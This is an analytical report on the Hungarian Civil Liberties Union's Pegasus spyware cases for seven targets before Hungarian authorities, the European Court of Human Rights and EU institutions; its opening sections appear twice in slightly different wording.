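# The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's Pegasus cases at the European Court of Human Rights and in the European Union

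## The people targeted and what Hungarian remedies gave them

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's Pegasus cases are legal proceedings on behalf of seven people whose phones carried traces of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group makes and sells to states. An operator who gets Pegasus onto a phone can read everything on it and switch on the microphone and camera without the owner noticing. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (Társaság a Szabadságjogokért, or TASZ, often called HCLU in English sources) is a Budapest rights group founded in 1994. It has taken the clients' complaints to Hungarian ministers, members of parliament, authorities and courts, and has also gone to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

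The affair became public on 18 July 2021, when an international consortium of journalists began publishing findings from a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected. About 300 of the targets were in Hungary, including journalists, lawyers, political activists, entrepreneurs and a former minister, according to DW's *Hungarian journalists sue state over Pegasus spyware* (2022). Viktor Orbán's government at first denied everything. In November 2021, Lajos Kósa, a senior member of parliament for the governing party Fidesz, let slip to reporters that the Interior Ministry had bought Pegasus. Prosecutors called this "not in line with the facts". Direkt36, the investigative site that broke the story in Hungary, reports in its 2023 overview *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations* that the buyer was an intelligence service under the ministry,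 so the prosecutors may have been right in a narrow sense. The government later admitted that its services had used the spyware, but insisted that all the surveillance was legal.

### The seven clients

Four of the seven are journalists. Szabolcs Panyi of Direkt36 helped uncover the affair. He also wrote the overview just cited, so he is both a party and a source. Brigitta Csikász exposed corruption cases, and the spyware's operator was active even on her daughter's birthday. Dávid Dercsényi had written several articles about a Syrian man convicted of terrorism in Hungary. Dániel Németh had photographed the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, on holiday on a billionaire's yacht. Ilona Patócs is a lawyer who defended a man convicted in the Prisztás murder, a case that raised questions about links between politics and organised crime and changed course after the hacking. Adrien Beauduin, a Belgian,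 was a student at the Central European University in Budapest and joined the protests over its fate. TASZ had already defended him successfully in a criminal case. The seventh client has chosen to remain anonymous.

These profiles come from TASZ's own account of the first year, *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair*. They make a political motive plausible, but only by inference from each person's work and the timing. No Hungarian authority has told any of the seven why it was interested in them.

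A number on the leaked list, forensic traces on a phone, and proof of who ordered the surveillance are different kinds of evidence. A number on the list means that a Pegasus customer selected it, but not that the phone was infected or even that its owner was a target. Direkt36 traced one Hungarian number to an intelligence officer who had probably been testing Pegasus on himself. Forensic traces are much better evidence. The most detailed account of them is in a constitutional complaint that the lawyer Hüttl (2024) filed for a press photographer. The published copy omits the client's name, but the description fits Németh. After the July revelations, the photographer ran a system diagnosis on two iPhones and sent the files to an organisation in Toronto, which found Pegasus on both. A second examination, of backups, gave the same result. The attackers had broken into one phone between 1 and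 9 July 2021 and the other between 5 and 9 July, using an iMessage that the owner did not have to open.

Such an examination cannot show which Hungarian service asked for the attack or on what grounds, even if it dates the attack to the week. NSO sells only to states, so the traces point to a state, and the Hungarian government's admission makes it fairly clear that the state was Hungary. But the Special Service for National Security, which operated Pegasus, did the technical work for the other Hungarian services.

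### How the justice minister authorises surveillance

When the purpose is national security, a Hungarian service generally needs permission from the justice minister, not a judge. The service submits a request, which one member of the government initiates and another, the justice minister, decides. If the minister agrees, the surveillance goes ahead, and nobody ever tells the person concerned. Remport and Vissy (2026) report in *Jogi kontroll, alapjogvédelem, valódi nemzetbiztonság*, TASZ's proposals for reform, that the minister decides without knowing what technology the service means to use, which TASZ learned only through its Pegasus litigation. The minister's lack of this information seems to me more damaging than the political control over the decision.

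## The people targeted and what Hungarian remedies gave them

The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's Pegasus cases are legal proceedings on behalf of seven people whose phones carried traces of Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group makes and sells to states. Once Pegasus is installed, an operator can read everything on the phone and switch on its microphone and camera without the owner noticing. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union (Társaság a Szabadságjogokért, or TASZ, often called HCLU in English sources) is a Budapest rights group founded in 1994. It has taken the clients' complaints to Hungarian ministers, members of parliament, authorities and courts, and has also gone to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

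The affair became public on 18 July 2021, when an international consortium of journalists began publishing findings from a leaked list of some 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's customers had selected. About 300 of the targets were in Hungary, including journalists, lawyers, political activists, entrepreneurs and a former minister, according to DW's *Hungarian journalists sue state over Pegasus spyware* (2022). Viktor Orbán's government at first denied everything. In November 2021, Lajos Kósa, a senior MP for the governing party Fidesz, let slip to reporters that the Interior Ministry had bought Pegasus. Prosecutors called this "not in line with the facts". They may have been technically right, because the buyer was an intelligence service under the ministry, according to *What happened in Hungary since the Pegasus spyware revelations*, a 2023 overview by Direkt36, the investigative site that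 broke the story in Hungary. The government later admitted that its services had used the spyware but insisted that all the surveillance was legal.

### The seven clients

Four of the seven clients are journalists. Szabolcs Panyi of Direkt36 helped uncover the affair. He also wrote the overview just cited, so he is both a party and a source. Brigitta Csikász exposed corruption cases and was under surveillance even on her daughter's birthday. Dávid Dercsényi had written several articles about a Syrian man convicted of terrorism in Hungary. Dániel Németh had photographed the foreign minister, Péter Szijjártó, on holiday on a billionaire's yacht. Ilona Patócs is a lawyer who defended a man convicted in the Prisztás murder. That case raised questions about links between politics and organised crime, and it changed course after the hacking. Adrien Beauduin, a Belgian student at the Central European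 University in Budapest, had joined the protests over the university, and TASZ had already defended him successfully in a criminal case. The seventh client has chosen to remain anonymous.

Most of these details come from TASZ's own account of the first year, *The Hungarian Government does everything to cover up the Pegasus affair*. They make a political motive plausible, but that motive is inferred from each person's work and from timing. TASZ says the state has never given any of its clients a meaningful explanation.

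A number on the leaked list, forensic traces on a phone, and proof of who ordered the surveillance are different kinds of evidence. A number on the list shows that some customer selected it, but not that the phone was infected or even that its owner was a target. Direkt36 traced one Hungarian number to an intelligence officer who had probably been testing Pegasus on himself. Forensic traces are much better evidence. A constitutional complaint that the lawyer Hüttl (2024) filed for a press photographer describes such traces in detail. The published copy omits the client's name, but the description fits Németh. After the July revelations, the photographer ran a system diagnosis on two iPhones and sent the files to an organisation in Toronto, which found Pegasus on both. A second examination, of backups, gave the same result. The attackers had broken into one phone between 1 and 9 July 2021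 and the other between 5 and 9 July, using an iMessage that needed no click from the owner.

The traces found in such an examination point to a state, because NSO sells only to states, and the government's admission makes it fairly clear that the state was Hungary. But the Special Service for National Security, which operated Pegasus, did the technical work for the other Hungarian services. Even someone who can date the attack to the week does not know which service asked for it or on what grounds.

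### How the justice minister authorises surveillance

To carry out surveillance for national security purposes, a Hungarian security service generally needs permission from the justice minister, not a judge. One member of the government therefore initiates the surveillance and another decides on the request. Nobody tells the person concerned, either at the time or later. *Jogi kontroll, alapjogvédelem, valódi nemzetbiztonság* (Remport and Vissy, 2026), TASZ's proposals for reform, adds that the minister decides without knowing what technology the service means to use, which TASZ learned only through its Pegasus litigation. The minister therefore cannot judge whether the surveillance is proportionate, since copying the entire contents of a phone is a very different intrusion from listening to one phone line.

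For a time, the justice minister did not personally sign surveillance authorisations. Judit Varga, who held the post when the affair broke, said she had entrusted the task to her state secretary, Pál Völner. The law allows this only when the minister is unable to act, not as a standing arrangement. However, most of the surveillance that Direkt36 uncovered dates from the tenure of her predecessor, László Trócsányi.

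TASZ sued the justice ministry for statistics on secret surveillance requests and won after several years. Hüttl and Máté Szabó (2026) report in *A jogállam egy Tisza-kormány alatt is ott kezdődik* that the ministry received 6,129 new requests between 1 January 2017 and 30 July 2021, or about 111 a month. The usable figure for refusals covers a longer period. Népszava's *Kiadták az adatokat, csaknem 19 ezer titkos megfigyelést engedélyeztek* (2026) gives ministry data for 2010 to April 2026, with 18,906 authorisations and 50 refusals. Even if all 50 refusals fell within the four and a half years covered by TASZ's figures, ministers refused less than 1% of the requests in that period.

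Remport and Vissy exaggerate slightly when they write that the minister grants permission in every case. A low refusal rate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the services might submit only their strongest requests, and Remport and Vissy concede that judges, too, can come to approve requests without scrutiny. The figures are stronger evidence when considered with the missing information about technology and the improper delegation to Völner.

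### What each remedy produced

TASZ announced its campaign in January 2022 with six clients; Patócs joined later. Within the first year of the scandal it had filed 11 complaints with ministers and parliament's national security committee, a joint complaint with the ombudsman, seven cases with the data protection authority (NAIH), and 12 lawsuits. With the Israeli lawyer Eitay Mack, it also asked Israel's attorney general to investigate how Pegasus had received an export licence for Hungary. Hüttl writes that TASZ took on most of the proceedings expecting to lose, in order to collect fragments of information about the system and put violations on record.

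The complaints to ministers gave no client a usable explanation. In parliament, government members first boycotted the national security committee, and when it did meet, its minutes were made secret until 2050. Media Defence's *The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and its coordinated fight*, an interview with TASZ's director, suggests that the committee then found no breach of the journalists' rights, though it calls the body the "National Security Council". The ombudsman declined to act and pointed to NAIH. TASZ calls this baseless because the Constitutional Court had already held that the ombudsman must investigate abuses by the secret services.

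NAIH investigated, and in February 2022 its president, Attila Péterfalvi, announced that the use of Pegasus had been justified in every case, Hungary Today reported. He had checked, among other things, whether permits existed and were in proper form. The services had told him that the people named in the press posed national security risks. The full findings are classified until the end of 2050, so nobody outside can test that claim. But NAIH found the delegation to Völner unlawful. TASZ objects that the authority measured the surveillance only against Hungarian law and never considered whether that law itself restricted people's rights too far.

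Prosecutors, who had opened a criminal investigation and heard Panyi as a witness, closed it in June 2022 because they considered the surveillance lawful.

That left the clients to ask the services directly. Between 2018 and May 2022 the Constitution Protection Office, Hungary's domestic counterintelligence agency, received 270 requests for access to classified personal data and granted none. In December 2021 the press photographer asked the office whether it held classified data about him and, if so, who had classified it and for how long. Two weeks later the office refused, citing a section of the National Security Act and giving no further reasons. In court, it argued that merely confirming that it held data on someone would reveal information about its operations, and that outsiders could use such requests to work out what files it held.

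The case then spent more than a year going between courts that disagreed over whether it was civil or administrative. The Kúria, Hungary's supreme court, decided in March 2023 that it was administrative, and the Budapest court dismissed the claim later that year. The judges said that they could check whether the office had followed the correct procedure, but not whether a security risk existed. Hüttl responded to the mapping argument in his complaint to the Constitutional Court. He argued that an occasional disclosure reveals no pattern, and that if the surveillance never had a genuine security purpose, secrecy protects only the abuse.

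On 13 May 2025 the Constitutional Court, in *IV/518/2024* (2025), annulled the judgment. It held that a service may not refuse automatically and that a court must examine whether the refusal is necessary and proportionate in the particular case. This was a gain in principle, because TASZ had complained in 2022 that the Constitutional Court would not review such judgments. But the court added that its decision created no direct duty to hand anything over. Nearly three and a half years after the request, the photographer still did not know whether the office had a file on him.

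Other clients won rulings. In November 2022 a court ordered the Constitution Protection Office to reconsider its refusal to give Panyi access. Beauduin won a first-instance judgment requiring a security agency to disclose whether it had processed his data. PEGA Coalition, a network of groups working against spyware, calls this a rare breakthrough. Courts twice ordered NAIH to investigate properly. Ádám Remport of TASZ, writing in Media Defence's *Spotlight on Hungary*, expected the Kúria to overturn the Beauduin and NAIH rulings. It is unclear how those rulings fared on appeal, but they have not led to any meaningful disclosure. TASZ has since started what it describes as the first Hungarian lawsuit in which a civil court examines whether the handling of classified data, presumably from secret surveillance, was lawful.

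The government, NAIH and the prosecutors all said that the surveillance was lawful. TASZ largely accepts that it may have complied with Hungarian law, apart from Völner's signatures, but sees this as the main problem, because the Strasbourg Court had already found in 2016 that the Hungarian rules lacked adequate safeguards against abuse. If TASZ is right, institutions that check only for compliance with Hungarian law will keep finding nothing wrong.

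### After the change of government

In May 2026 a Tisza party government under Péter Magyar replaced Orbán's. Tisza had promised in its programme to investigate the Pegasus affair and publish every detail. So far the clients have seen little of this. On 31 July Panyi wrote to the Constitution Protection Office and to the Information Office, the foreign intelligence service, asking who had watched him over the past decade, on whose orders, by what means and why. Neither replied by his deadline of 6 August. In the lawsuit he brought with TASZ, the Constitution Protection Office, now under leadership appointed by the new government, again refused him access, according to Népszava's *Panyi Szabolcs kikérte a róla szóló megfigyelési anyagokat, de nem járt sikerrel* (2026). Panyi said government sources had told him that the services had a strong reflex to protect the institution and its current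 and former staff.

Around the start of December, Magyar announced that a report on the previous government's use of the secret services against political opponents would be public within days. TASZ responded on 1 December that publication was not enough. Magyar Hírlap's *A TASZ szerint az érintetteknek is tudniuk kell* (2026) reports its demand that the state tell each person, including those who still don't know they were targets, why it watched them, what it collected, who had access and how they used the material. Only then could they seek redress in court. TASZ also warned against using the process to settle political scores. It noted that Panyi still had no answer to his letters.

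Magyar told a press conference on 4 December that the Constitution Protection Office had regularly worked against Tisza on political orders. He hoped to release part of the report once parliament's national security committee had discussed it, according to RTL's *Magyar Péter* (2026). Fidesz denied breaking the law. Magyar's allegations concerned his own party and the people around it, and it is unclear whether the report will contain anything about the seven clients.

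### Exhausting remedies, and the two European systems

The Hungarian proceedings also matter because, under the European Convention on Human Rights, the Strasbourg Court hears a case only after the applicant has used the remedies available at home. This rule, known as the exhaustion of domestic remedies, gives a state the chance to put things right itself. It covers only effective remedies, those that offer a realistic prospect of redress, so an applicant may skip the others. But an applicant who misjudges whether a remedy is effective risks having the case rejected. When the campaign group Privacy International challenged hacking by the British agency GCHQ, the Strasbourg Court did not consider the substance of the case because the group had not first exhausted the British remedies.

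TASZ's central complaint is that Hungary offers no effective remedy, but the safest way to establish this is to try every available remedy, which takes years. Its partial victories also complicate the complaint, because the Hungarian state could cite the 2025 Constitutional Court decision as a sign that the domestic courts work.

The Strasbourg Court belongs to the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union and has its own treaty, the Convention. An individual can bring a case there against a state, and the judgment binds that state. The European Commission and the European Parliament are institutions of the EU, which has 27 members and its own body of law. Hungary belongs to both the Council of Europe and the EU. Anyone may complain to the Commission that a member state is breaking EU law, without first exhausting domestic remedies, but the Commission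 can choose not to pursue the complaint.

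## Applications to the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights found against Hungary over its rules on secret surveillance in *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), five years before the Pegasus revelations. The applicants, Máté Szabó and Beatrix Vissy, worked for a Budapest watchdog organisation that criticised the government. Both later joined TASZ and wrote much of its work on surveillance, so TASZ's interpretation of the judgment is largely the applicants' own.

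The applicants challenged a provision of the Police Act on the Anti-Terrorism Task Force, a police unit that began work in 2011. The unit may secretly search homes, record what happens in them, open post and read electronic communications. It needs a judge's permission when it investigates particular crimes, but only the justice minister's when it gathers intelligence for national security. The minister gives permission for 90 days at a time and can extend it, but has no right to know what the surveillance has produced so far. In these cases the unit follows the National Security Act, which also governs the intelligence services, so the judgment concerns the same authorisation procedure that applied to Pegasus.

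Szabó and Vissy went first to Hungary's Constitutional Court. In November 2013 it required ministers to give reasons for their decisions but otherwise upheld the system, because it considered parliament's national security committee and the ombudsman sufficient controls. Szabó and Vissy applied to the European Court of Human Rights on 13 May 2014.

On 12 January 2016 the Strasbourg Court held unanimously in *Szabó and Vissy* that Hungary had violated Article 8 of the Convention, which protects private life. In TASZ's *Communication under Rule 9.2 of the Rules of the Committee of Ministers* (2022), the two applicants sorted the Court's criticisms into six defects. The law covered too many people and too many situations, and it left the duration of surveillance uncertain. No independent body, which should normally be a court, supervised the minister's decision or the surveillance itself. There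 was no way to remedy individual violations afterwards, and nobody had to tell the person concerned about the surveillance. The ombudsman did not fill this gap, since the Court noted that the applicants had shown that the office had never looked into secret surveillance.

The Court found no violation of Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, and awarded no damages. This is a limited setback for the Pegasus clients, whose main complaint is that no remedy they try in Hungary works. The Court treated the lack of remedies as a defect of the surveillance law under Article 8, and it has done the same in later Hungarian cases.

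### Who counts as a victim

The Court does not normally review laws in the abstract. An applicant must have victim status, meaning that the alleged violation affects them personally, and people under secret surveillance can rarely show that. The Court has made an exception for them since *Klass and Others v. Germany* in 1978, but for years applied it inconsistently. In some cases it accepted a challenge to the law itself, while in others it required a "reasonable likelihood" that the state had watched the applicant. It reconciled the two approaches in *Roman Zakharov v. Russia* in December 2015.

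Under that test, the Court first asks whether the law could apply to the applicant, either because it targets a group the applicant belongs to or because it lets the state intercept anyone's communications. It then asks whether the country offers an effective remedy to people who suspect they are under surveillance. If there is no such remedy, the applicant may challenge the law without showing any risk of surveillance; otherwise, they must show that their personal situation puts them at risk.

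An employee of a Hungarian NGO whose phone carries no trace of spyware can still complain to the Court about the surveillance law itself, because she meets both conditions for doing so. The first is that the law could affect her, and the Court observed in *Szabó and Vissy* that the authorities could intercept the communications of any person in Hungary if they thought it necessary on the grounds in the law. The second is a lack of adequate remedies, which the Court has repeatedly found in Hungary.

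TASZ writes that applicants must show both inadequate safeguards and a high-risk status. This is stricter than *Roman Zakharov*, which does not require high-risk status where remedies are missing. Showing it is still sensible, because the NGO employee would need evidence of risk if the government persuaded the Court that Hungarian remedies now work. TASZ has some such evidence from 2016 and 2017, when three senior government politicians, including the prime minister, argued that the secret services should deal with NGOs they assigned to the "Soros network", named after the financier George Soros.

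The press photographer whose two iPhones carried traces of Pegasus could bring the same challenge without mentioning the traces. The traces also allow him to complain that the state hacked his phones in July 2021 without good reason. Hungary would find it hard to deny that he is a victim, because it has admitted using Pegasus and NAIH's president declared every use of it justified. The Court could then examine whether surveilling him was necessary, a question that does not arise for the NGO employee.

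This difference could decide cases if the new government changes the law. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), the Court repeated that it judges an abstract complaint about a surveillance system by the law in force when it examines admissibility, not when the applicant applied. An adequate reform could therefore defeat the NGO employee's complaint. The photographer's complaint about July 2021 should survive, because the rule does not apply to specific instances of surveillance.

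### What TASZ has lodged

TASZ announced its campaign in *Pegasus case* in January 2022, saying that it would first pursue Hungarian remedies for its six clients at the time. It was also launching a "multitude of lawsuits" in Strasbourg for a wider group of journalists and NGO members whom the government had stigmatised. Ádám Remport of TASZ then told DW that the organisation would go to Strasbourg "if necessary", which suggests that it had not yet lodged any applications for those six clients.

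By May 2026 TASZ had apparently started proceedings at the Strasbourg Court. Remport and Vissy write that it represents the seven Pegasus victims before Hungarian courts, NAIH, the Constitutional Court and the Strasbourg Court. PEGA Coalition also reports that TASZ has started proceedings in Strasbourg. But Remport and Vissy list all these institutions in one sentence that covers both the seven clients and other people whom the state probably watched unlawfully, so it does not establish that each of the seven has an application in Strasbourg. Neither source gives application numbers, filing dates or the articles invoked. The applications probably invoke Article 8 and, for the four journalists, Article 10, on free expression.

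It is also unclear whether the Court has communicated any of these applications, that is, asked the government to respond to them. The Court's *Press country profile* (2026), updated in July, mentions no decided or pending Pegasus case against Hungary. This is weak evidence, since the profile covers only cases that the Court considers noteworthy, and 470 applications against Hungary were pending at the start of the year. In 2025, the Court declared inadmissible or struck out 1,065 of the 1,135 applications concerning Hungary that it dealt with.

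There is even less evidence that TASZ lodged the wider action, and it may never have done so. TASZ spoke of "launching" it with the human rights lawyer Balázs Tóth in January 2022, but a TASZ page with an update from August 2022 still describes it as planned. Remport and Vissy do not mention it in their 2026 list of TASZ's surveillance work.

The only pending case in the Court's profile also concerns secret surveillance in Hungary. András Knopp, an 88-year-old businessman, fears that the Hungarian authorities recorded his calls and monitored his emails at the request of the United States, which was investigating him for alleged racketeering. He applied in May 2018, and the Court communicated *Knopp v. Hungary* (2019) to the government a year and a half later. According to the Court's notice *Knopp v. Hungary* (2026), the chamber handling the case passed it to the 17-judge Grand Chamber in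 June 2026. Chambers do this when a case raises a serious question about the Convention or might lead to inconsistent case law, so the Grand Chamber's ruling could well settle points on which the Pegasus applications depend. Knopp has already waited eight years, which gives some idea of how long TASZ's clients can expect to wait.

### Later judgments against Hungary

After 2016 the Hungarian government increasingly argued that NAIH provided the independent control that the Court had found missing. The Court rejected this argument on 29 September 2022 in *Hüttl v. Hungary*, which TASZ lists among its own cases. In *Klaudia Csikós v. Hungary* (2024), the Court summarised that ruling as finding that NAIH's powers were too limited to provide external, independent scrutiny of surveillance.

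According to TASZ's 2022 submission, when NAIH investigates the security services, it may not see documents that would identify sources, reveal technical details of surveillance methods or undermine obligations to foreign partner services. One such item is enough to withhold the whole document. NAIH can ask the responsible minister to examine the material instead, but it then relies on a member of the government under investigation. After *Hüttl*, the government can hardly argue in Strasbourg that NAIH's approval of the Pegasus surveillance settles the matter.

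*Klaudia Csikós* is probably the most useful precedent for TASZ's four journalists. Csikós, who wrote about murder cases for the daily *Blikk*, believed the authorities had tapped her phone in November 2015 to identify her police sources. She complained to the police, the interior minister, parliament's national security committee and a court, but none of them told her whether anyone had listened to her calls.

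The government objected that Csikós should also have gone to NAIH or sued for damages. The Court replied that a person who has pursued one remedy need not try another with essentially the same aim. It added that the government had not produced any Hungarian case in which a civil action had worked. On 28 November 2024 it found violations of Articles 8 and 10, because she had no adequate procedure for challenging the alleged surveillance and no authority had weighed its effect on press freedom. It awarded her €6,500 in damages.

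TASZ's clients have complained to ministers and the same parliamentary committee with no better result, so the Court's reasoning on exhaustion of domestic remedies should help them. But if TASZ's new civil lawsuit over classified data succeeds, the government could cite it as the example of a successful domestic claim that it lacked against Csikós.

The judgment also shows that an applicant can win and learn little about the surveillance. The Court said that it could not rule on whether the authorities had tapped Csikós's phone, and found against Hungary only because of the lack of safeguards. The Pegasus clients have forensic evidence, which she did not, but the Court could decide their cases in the same way. They would then have a judgment against Hungary but still not know who had watched them or why.

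*Szelényi* is less closely related to the Pegasus cases. It concerned "integrity testing", in which undercover officers give public employees an opportunity for misconduct and may secretly observe them. A doctor and three other public employees challenged the law itself. The Court accepted them as victims because the law targeted their professions and gave them no remedy, and in February 2026 it found a violation of Article 8. The authorities had to tell people that a test had ended, but not whether they had used secret surveillance during it, and the Court held that this made it inherently difficult to seek a remedy. A new Hungarian law that only told Pegasus targets that they had once been watched would probably fail for the same reason.

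### The intervention in Brejza v. Poland

TASZ has also tried to influence the Court's approach to spyware through a Polish case. Krzysztof Brejza was an opposition politician when the Polish authorities infected his phone with Pegasus. They obtained ten years of his messages, rearranged them and passed them to the press, according to PEGA Coalition. TASZ and three partners (Data Rights France, the Greek group Homo Digitalis and the Catalan group Irídia) filed a third-party intervention, a written submission by someone who is not a party to the case. Their joint text, TASZ's *Written comment* (2025), covers nine applications. It is dated 26 February 2025, and TASZ (2025) announced it on 10 March. Other Pegasus cases are also pending, including those from Azerbaijan in which Access Now intervened through *Joint Written Submissions* (2026).

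TASZ's *HCLU and three partner organisations intervene in the Polish Pegasus case* summarises the submission in three arguments. One is that people under surveillance have no workable remedy, so the Court should relax the exhaustion rule as it has already relaxed the test for victim status. The interveners write that a target in Hungary who challenges a service's automatic refusal of access spends about two years in court and, after winning, receives only the file number of a classified document. The target must then ask for permission to read the document, which the authorities systematically refuse. The interveners argue that an applicant should be able to skip a remedy that is plainly ineffective on the face of the law or demonstrably ineffective in practice.

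The interveners also argue that governments use national security as a pretext. This would violate Article 18 of the Convention, which forbids states from restricting rights for purposes the Convention does not allow. They point out that the Hungarian authorities invoked national security in every procedure that TASZ started for its clients. That alone proves little, because authorities with a genuine reason would invoke it too. The argument also doesn't fit Brejza's case well, since the Polish authorities said they were fighting corruption.

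The remaining argument is that spyware does more harm than ordinary interception because it gives the operator control of the whole device. The interveners cite Indian cases in which attackers planted false evidence on activists' computers. But they acknowledge that those attackers used malware other than Pegasus, and they think the Polish authorities probably altered Brejza's messages only after copying them. Their argument is stronger on the quantity of data, since a live wiretap would probably not have produced ten years of messages.

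They derive fairly detailed demands from this. Whoever authorises spyware should know exactly what it can do, the operator should log every access, and the intrusion should narrow as the operation goes on. Courts should be able to declassify unlawfully collected material and show it to the person concerned. This last measure would give TASZ's clients what they have been seeking since 2021 and what the applicant in *Klaudia Csikós* did not receive.

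Polish authorities have since found that the use of Pegasus broke Polish law. PEGA Coalition reports that the Polish government is still resisting the Court's review, but does not give the government's legal grounds. Poland may be arguing that its own investigations make a judgment unnecessary. The case appears to be pending. Hungary's new government will face a similar choice if the Court communicates TASZ's applications, because it too has condemned its predecessor's surveillance but would have to answer for it in Strasbourg.

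### Carrying out the 2016 judgment

Hungary has been legally required to fix its surveillance law since *Szabó and Vissy* became final in June 2016. The Committee of Ministers, a Council of Europe body that represents the member states' governments, monitors whether Hungary complies.

At first Hungary seemed willing to comply with the judgment. The Interior Ministry consulted NAIH in October 2016 and published a draft law in August 2017. The draft would have defined the conditions for surveillance more clearly, involved NAIH in authorisation and let it investigate the legality of surveillance during and after an operation. TASZ thought the draft fell short of what the judgment required but would have added essential safeguards. The draft stalled in discussions within the government and never reached parliament.

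In January 2021 the government sent the Committee a revised action plan that mostly explained the delay. The government said that the Court's findings were partly ambiguous, that the Interior Ministry was studying other EU countries' laws, and that other pending cases would show whether NAIH's powers were sufficient. In TASZ's reply of 26 January 2022, Szabó and Vissy argued that even if the judgment left Hungary some choice between acceptable systems, this did not justify keeping one that the Court had already found unacceptable. They also noted that the government had not mentioned NAIH in its 2014 defence, although the authority had existed since 2012. Eight months after the reply, the Court ruled in *Hüttl* that NAIH's powers were insufficient.

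TASZ asked the Committee to examine the case under its enhanced procedure, which it reserves for urgent or complex problems. It also wanted the Committee to call on Hungary to transfer authorisation to an independent body, preferably the courts, define the conditions for surveillance precisely, and notify people afterwards. It is unclear whether the government ever answered the submission directly. Later in 2022, TASZ reported that the government was still telling the Council of Europe that the necessary analysis took time. By TASZ's count, the government had meanwhile amended the National Security Act nearly 20 times without correcting the defects.

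In May 2026, just as the government changed, Remport and Vissy proposed a reform that goes well beyond those requests. They still want judges to authorise surveillance, but no longer regard that as enough. TASZ had told the Strasbourg Court in the Brejza case that Hungarian judges approved every national security request that came before them between 2010 and 2021. Remport and Vissy therefore propose rotating the judges, training them regularly and having panels decide. Whoever decides should also receive all the information needed to assess how intrusive the surveillance would be, including information about the technology.

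Remport and Vissy want the services to notify people who were under surveillance once doing so no longer endangers national security, and to justify any refusal case by case. They argue that a person without clear proof of surveillance should still be able to go to court, and that the judges should see the classified files even if the applicant cannot. The power to review classification should pass from NAIH to the courts, they say, because NAIH has never ordered a service to declassify anything on the ground that it had unlawfully restricted a person's rights. For past abuses, they propose an inquiry that includes judges and possibly civil society, and redress through information, an apology and perhaps money.

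These proposals would address the main defects that the Court identified in 2016, and the right to go to court without proof would also address its criticism in *Klaudia Csikós*. It is unclear whether the government has drafted a bill on them or the Committee of Ministers has taken a new decision. On 1 December 2026 TASZ was still demanding that the state notify everyone it had watched, which suggests that no duty to do so is yet in force.

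## The complaint to the European Commission and the evidence to the European Parliament

Nobody in Strasbourg disputes that the Convention covers secret surveillance, but in the EU, TASZ first had to show that EU law applied. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to the member states, and the Hungarian authorities maintained that Pegasus served national security.

### National security in EU law

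The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has limited this reservation. In *Privacy International* (2020), which concerned British intelligence agencies' bulk collection of communications data, it ruled that a national security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". The European Parliament's *Report of the investigation of alleged contraventions and maladministration* (2023) relies on this ruling to argue that a government cannot justify spyware merely by mentioning national security.

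The ruling is of limited use to TASZ. It concerned a British law that made telecoms companies hand over their customers' data, and EU law already regulated how those companies handled it. The Court said in the same judgment that the EU's rules on electronic privacy do not apply when a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on the companies. Pegasus works this way, since its operator breaks directly into the phone. Tamás Bendik, an adviser at NAIH, told visiting members of the European Parliament (MEPs) that EU data protection law covers spyware used by the police but not by national security services, according to the Parliament's *Mission report following the mission to Hungary* (2023). TASZ based its complaint on a different area of EU law, the free movement of people.

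### The complaint for Adrien Beauduin

TASZ complained to the European Commission on 24 January 2022 on behalf of its Belgian client, Adrien Beauduin. He was exercising his right to free movement as a citizen of one member state studying in another. TASZ also counted university study as a form of employment, which would make the rules on workers apply.

It then argued that foreigners probably attract more attention from the secret services than Hungarians do, so Hungary may be discriminating against them. Hungarian law also protects people from surveillance less well than the law of other EU countries. Citizens of those countries therefore have more to fear in Hungary and may decide not to live there, especially if they are journalists or lawyers whose work depends on confidentiality. TASZ concluded that Hungary had infringed free movement and perhaps also Beauduin's right to privacy under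 the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

TASZ overstated the point about study. The Court of Justice has treated university courses as vocational training, to which students from other member states must have equal access, but that doesn't make every student a worker. The mistake matters little, because EU citizens can also move to another member state as students.

The discrimination claim is much weaker. TASZ offered no evidence that Hungary watched foreigners more than its own citizens. It argued that secrecy makes such evidence impossible to obtain and that EU citizens should not lose their rights as a result. That argument is a good reason for the Commission to ask Hungary how many of its targets were foreigners, but it does not show that Hungary treated them differently.

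Beauduin's account suggests another motive. Seikel's *Staatstrojaner untergraben die europäischen Werte* (2023) includes an unofficial, machine-made transcript of his evidence to MEPs. Amnesty International's analysts had dated the Pegasus traces on his phone to 18 and 19 December 2018, about five days after the police released him following his arrest at a demonstration. He thought the services wanted to find out what the student activists were planning. If so, they would have been just as interested in a Hungarian student. Dercsényi's former wife, a Greek citizen, used another of the phones on the leaked list, but the contract was in Dercsényi's name, so its listing is not evidence of an interest in foreigners either.

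TASZ could have argued that the surveillance deterred free movement without also alleging discrimination. In *Bosman* (1995), a case about football transfers, the Court of Justice held that a rule can breach free movement by discouraging people from moving, even if it applies equally to everyone. But in *Graf* (2000) it excluded effects that are too uncertain and indirect, and the Commission could have said the same about a general fear of surveillance. Beauduin was also a poor example of deterrence, because he stayed in Hungary after his arrest and learned about Pegasus only after he had left.

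The privacy claim depended on the rest of the complaint, because the Charter binds member states only when they are implementing EU law. If free movement did not bring the case within EU law, the Charter could not do so by itself.

### The Commission's rejection

On 19 April 2022, European Commission spokespeople said that spyware abuse was a matter for national authorities and that victims should go to their national courts, according to EUobserver's *EU Commission won't probe 'Pegasus' spyware abuse*. In August, the Commission rejected Beauduin's complaint.

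Accounts of the Commission's reasons differ. TASZ says the Commission merely listed EU laws for people whose data protection rights have been infringed, none of which applies to surveillance by national security services. Telex's *Judit Varga's talk about dollar-funded left ridiculous and shameful* (2023) adds that the Commission said it did not deal with individual cases. The European Parliament's final report says the Commission claimed it had no competence to intervene. None of these accounts mentions any answer to the free movement argument.

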